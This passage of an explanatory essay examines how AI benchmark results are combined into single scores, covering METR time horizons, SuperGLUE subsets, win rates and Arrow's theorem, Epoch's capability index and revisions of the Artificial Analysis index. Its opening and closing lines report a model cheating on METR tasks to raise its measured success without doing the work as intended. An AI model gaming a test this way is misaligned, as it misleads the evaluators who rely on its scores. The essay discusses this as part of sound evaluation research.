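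METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of existing models. Publishing the success curve would not have shown which figure to trust, since each scoring rule produces its own curve. Reporting all three figures was more informative than choosing one, because they show how much the result depends on the choice of rule.

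The cheating resembles causal Goodhart, because the model raised the measured success rate without completing the tasks as intended. Here the model itself found the trick during the test, unlike with the blurred attributions in ROAR or the ERASER wrapper. METR thinks the prompts and the wording of the task instructions can also affect how often cheating happens.

### The choice of tasks in SuperGLUE

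Most other headline numbers for AI models combine several benchmarks. GLUE, an early collection of language tasks, offered "a single-number metric that summarizes progress" (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, *SuperGLUE*, 2019). Wang and colleagues built SuperGLUE, a harder collection with the same kind of score, after models passed non-expert humans on GLUE in little more than a year.

Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021), in *The Benchmark Lottery*, tested how much the winner depends on which tasks a benchmark includes. They took the scores of about 55 models on eight SuperGLUE tasks and recomputed the average for every possible subset of tasks. The 70 possible subsets of four tasks produced six different winners and almost 60 different top-three or top-five rankings.

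The second result is less alarming than it sounds because many of the models were variants of the same basic design. If their scores were close, small differences could easily change the order of the top five. The six winners are a clearer sign of a problem, though here too a developer may lose little by choosing the second-best of several similar models. Judging that would require the size of the gaps between scores as well as the number of rankings.

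Leaving out a task gives it a weight of zero, so if each of two models is better on some tasks, their order depends on the weights, as with crossing removal curves. Dehghani and colleagues argue that averaging favours well-rounded models over those that excel at one task, which may not be what a user needs. They also think researchers gradually adapt their methods to the tasks the community has accepted. At first, a method can win without any gaming because the chosen tasks happen to suit it. But once researchers keep working on the methods that won, the choice of tasks influences what they build.

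The type of average can also affect rankings. *How not to Lie with a Benchmark* (2021) recalculated SuperGLUE with geometric and harmonic means, which penalise low scores more than the ordinary mean does. Humans moved from third place to first. However, the comparison also changed which tests were counted. The human score of 89.80 is the ordinary mean of eight tasks, but the published geometric mean of 88.73 and harmonic mean of 87.96 can be reproduced only by adding two diagnostic tests to those eight. The extra tests may therefore account for part of the change in ranking.

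### Mean win rates and Arrow's theorem

An average treats one percentage point as worth the same on every benchmark. To avoid this, HELM, a collection of language-model tests from Stanford University, introduced the mean win rate, which is the share of other models that a given model beats on each test, averaged over the tests. This is a rescaled version of the mean ranks that LATEC uses for explanation methods, and it also depends on which models are compared.

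Suppose model A beats model B on two of three tests. With only these two models, A has a mean win rate of 67% and B has 33%. Now add two versions of a third model, C and D, which are worse than both on the first two tests but fall between B and A on the third:

| Share of other models beaten | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 67% |
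| Model B | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 78% |

B now ranks above A, although neither model's results have changed. A company that released several similar models could change the order of its competitors this way without intending to.

Arrow's theorem, a result in voting theory from the 1950s, implies that no rule for combining rankings can avoid every such problem. Here the benchmarks are the voters and the models are the candidates. We want a rule that turns any set of benchmark rankings of three or more models into one overall ranking. The rule should rank model A above model B whenever every benchmark does, and its order of A and B should depend only on how the benchmarks order those two. The only rule that meets these conditions copies one benchmark's ranking and ignores the others.

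Comparing models in pairs by majority vote can fail to produce an overall winner. If three benchmarks rank the models A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then A beats B on two benchmarks, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. In *Inherent trade-offs between diversity and stability in multi-task benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt apply social choice theory to AI evaluation and argue that the more the rankings differ across a benchmark's tasks, the more easily irrelevant changes reorder the models.

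The theorem covers rules that use only rankings. It doesn't apply to an ordinary average of scores, because adding model C can't change the averages of A and B. But averaging assumes that a point on one benchmark is worth a fixed number of points on another. The theorem also requires the rule to work for every possible set of rankings, and real benchmarks often largely agree. If most benchmarks reflect one common ability, cycles like the one above should be rare. *Beyond Arrow* (2026), which cites Zhang and Hardt, looks for positive results in this area.

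### One scale in the Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI bases its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) on the assumption that different benchmarks measure a common ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which is meant for comparing models that took different tests. Models soon score close to 100% on any one benchmark, and developers replace it, so a model from 2023 and one from 2026 may have few tests in common, which makes their average scores hard to compare.

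The method comes from item response theory, which testing organisations use to compare students who answered different exam questions. Each model m has an ability Cₘ, and each benchmark b has a difficulty D_b and a slope a_b. The expected score is

score = 1/(1 + exp(−a_b(Cₘ − D_b))).

A computer estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values whose predicted scores best fit the observed ones. Results from models tested on both an old and a new benchmark make the two comparable. If those models score much lower on the new one, 40% on it can indicate more ability than 80% on the old one.

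For example, suppose two benchmarks have difficulties of 130 and 150, both with a slope of 0.1. A model with an ability of 140 should score 73% on the first and 27% on the second, and a model with an ability of 150 should score 88% and 50%. Between abilities of 170 and 180, the score on the easier benchmark rises only from 98% to 99%, so it hardly helps tell such models apart, while the score on the harder one rises from 88% to 95%. An ordinary average would still give the easier benchmark full weight, making the models look almost equal.

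The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, so only differences between models are meaningful. When the index launched, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. Epoch AI estimates all the values together, so new data about one model can slightly change another model's value even when that model's own results haven't changed.

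A single score can't show that a model is much better in one field than in others. Epoch AI acknowledges that a model may have a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field, so it also publishes indices for particular subjects, such as mathematics and software engineering. A model with a general ECI of 155 might have a mathematics ECI of 160, meaning it does as well on mathematics as one would expect from a model with a general ECI of 160.

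Epoch AI also acknowledges the risk of gaming. Some scores come from developers, who may publish only their best results, so Epoch AI adds scores from its own tests and from independent leaderboards that report every outcome. It requires scores on at least four benchmarks for each model. But if a developer has trained a model to do well on the benchmarks themselves, the index will overestimate the model's ability. Epoch AI sees some evidence that this is more common with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

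### GPT-6 Astra in different versions of one index

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a simpler composite, a weighted average of several tests run by the company Artificial Analysis, which has revised the index often. GPT-6 Astra scored 61 when OpenAI released it in September 2026, according to an Artificial Analysis announcement that the developer Simon Willison quoted on his blog. Within days, the model's score had dropped to 53.

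| Version of the index | Astra's score | Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra compared with Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At Astra's launch | 61 | equal | 5 points behind |
| 4.2 (4 September) | not given | 4 points ahead | behind |
| 4.3 (7 September) | 53 | 6 points ahead | equal |
| 5 (27 October) | 57 | not given | 8 points ahead |

Harder tests lower the scores of all models, so a fall from 61 to 53 doesn't mean that Astra got worse. But the gaps between models also changed. At launch, a reader would have concluded that Astra was no better than its predecessor, Sol. Four days later, the same index showed a clear improvement.

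Artificial Analysis (2026) explains that version 4.2 added tests of office work and of reasoning about long documents, and removed a science test on which models already scored very highly. It also doubled the weight of private test material to 40% to make gaming harder, which is also the purpose of MIB's private test set. Version 4.3 replaced Terminal-Bench, which tests work on a computer's command line, with a harder edition. Astra scored 59.1% on the new edition and Sol scored 39.9%. Because the test has a weight of 10%, this difference accounts for 1.9 of the six points between their overall scores.

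These revisions came just after a major release, so Artificial Analysis may have known how the new model did on the new tests when it made the switch. There is no sign that it chose the tests to favour Astra. It says it had planned the changes for months and delayed them to keep the index stable during earlier launches, and it published the weights. Still, revising an index after the results are known gives its designers a choice that a fixed rule would not.

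The total score in Version 5 hides which models do best on each of its nine tests. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first with 58, one point ahead of Astra, but Opus 5.5 led on only three tests. Five other models led on the remaining six. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 12 points behind Opus 5.5 overall but had the best result on Terminal-Bench, with 67%, so someone choosing a model for command-line work by total score would not have picked it.

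The one-point lead also depends on the weights. Opus 5.5 beat Astra by 68% to 64% on HLE-Diamond, a set of difficult academic questions, and lost by 61% to 72% on CritPt, a set of physics research problems. Each benchmark has a weight of 10% in the index. Moving HLE-Diamond's weight to CritPt would lower Opus 5.5's overall score by 0.7 points and raise Astra's by 0.8, which would probably put Astra first. This is uncertain because the published figures are rounded and Astra's CritPt result is from a lower effort setting than its overall score. Small technical decisions can have a similar effect. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the language model that grades some answers. Most scores moved by less than a point, but one rose by 2.7 points.

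The new version made a much bigger difference for open-weight models. GLM-5.3 fell from at least 42 in version 4.3 to 32 in version 5, while Astra rose by four points. The open models may just be worse at the harder tasks that now make up more of the index. Epoch AI's remark about open-weight models suggests another explanation, that private tests exposed models trained to do well on public ones. But Artificial Analysis found the widest gap between open and closed models on two public tests, HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, a new test of scientific work, so gaming of public tests can't be the main explanation there.

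A model's score also depends on how much effort it puts into each answer, which developers let users set. Artificial Analysis usually quotes the score at the highest setting. Opus 5.5 scores 35 at low effort, at a cost of $0.98 per task, and 58 at maximum effort, at $10.04. GPT-6.1 Sol scores 55 at maximum effort, at $1.27. For anyone with a budget of a dollar or two per task, GPT-6.1 Sol therefore scores much higher than Opus 5.5, which reverses the headline ranking.

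The top of the ranking has changed twice more since October. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reported that Google's model scored 59, one point above Opus 5.5. Claude Fable 5.2 now leads with 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. That lead also depends on the effort setting. In late November, the blogger thezvi pointed out in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Fable 5.2 is ahead only at maximum effort. One setting lower, it ties with its main rivals at 62.

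### The case for one number

Artificial Analysis acknowledges that its index has limitations and may not suit every use, but still calls it more useful for comparing language models than any other existing metric. That claim is hard to test, though there are good reasons to publish such a number.

With a single number per model, researchers can follow progress over time. A table of benchmarks can't show whether progress is speeding up when half of its columns are empty for older models and the other half have reached 100%. Ability estimated with the Rosetta Stone method rose in a roughly straight line over time, although the calculation didn't use dates. METR also needed one quantity per model to find that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

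This use requires a stable definition, but the tests in a fixed weighted average eventually become too easy. Artificial Analysis replaces tests, which keeps its index useful for choosing a current model but makes old and new scores incomparable. Globaia, a website that had used the index to chart progress since 2023, switched to ECI in November 2026 because version 5 of the index covered only the newest models. Artificial Analysis now also offers a Progress Index, which uses item response theory to keep one scale over time. Separate scores for choosing a model and tracking progress make sense, because no single score does both well.

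A fixed formula also prevents developers from choosing their own comparisons. A company that publishes a table decides which benchmarks to include, and thezvi describes OpenAI's launch charts for its GPT-6.2 models as "somewhat selected", as such charts always are. An independent index includes the tests on which a model did badly. This protection works only if outsiders choose and run the tests, and revising the index weakens it. But a revision applies to all models at once, whereas a company can choose different benchmarks for every launch.

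Broad conclusions may not depend much on which index one uses. *Frontier Lag* (2026) examined 18,574 academic papers to measure how far the models they tested were behind the best available ones. Its main analysis used ECI. Replacing ECI with the Artificial Analysis index, or with ratings from people who vote on pairs of chatbot answers, did not change the direction of the main result, though the Artificial Analysis index was available for only 55% of the papers. Large gaps between models are fairly safe to report with any reasonable index, but gaps of one or two points depend on the version, the weights and the grader.

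### Performance profiles and interquartile means

A report can give a summary number and still show the spread of results. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal et al., 2021) recommends performance profiles for systems that learn to play video games. Researchers train such a system several times on each game and rescale the scores, for example so that 0 is random play and 1 is human level. The profile shows, for each score τ, the share of all runs that scored above τ, so a higher curve means better performance.

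They also suggest an alternative to the mean and the median. The interquartile mean (IQM) leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the runs and averages the rest. Suppose two systems have these made-up scores on eight games, with one run each:

- System A scores 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 and 8.0.
- System B scores 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.4.

| | Above 0.5 | Above 0.75 | Above 1 | Above 2 | Mean | Median | IQM |
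|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 5 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| System B | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A has the higher mean because a single game contributes 1.0 of its 1.5 points. The IQM excludes that game and ranks B first. The profile shows both facts, since B's curve is above A's up to human level and A's is above B's beyond 1.4, B's best score.

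The profile gives all the usual summaries. The median is the score at which the curve passes 50%, and if no score is negative, the mean over tasks is the area under the curve. If one system's profile is above the other's at every τ, that system has the better mean, median and IQM. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels* (2022) calls this stochastic dominance. If the profiles cross, which system scores better can depend on the summary used, as it does here.

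The IQM changes less than the mean when one run goes unusually well, and it uses more of the data than the median. But it can hide failures. If B scored zero on its two worst games, its IQM would still be 1.0. The left end of the profile is more useful to someone who needs a system that never fails badly. A profile doesn't show which game produced which score, so a user who cares about one game still needs the full table.

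Agarwal and colleagues add confidence bands by resampling the runs within each game many times and redrawing the profile each time. The bands show whether two profiles differ by more than chance, even with only ten runs per game. Leaderboards seldom provide this information for a one-point lead.

Profiles need scores on a common scale, which human performance provides for video games. Collections of language-model tests often have no such reference, and 40% on one test may be a greater achievement than 80% on another. METR solves this by using human working time as the scale. Its website shows every model's success on individual tasks along with the fitted curve and the horizon, so readers can see the slope that the headline figure leaves out. With GPT-5.6 Sol, though, METR would have to decide how to count the cheating before it could draw either the curve or a profile.
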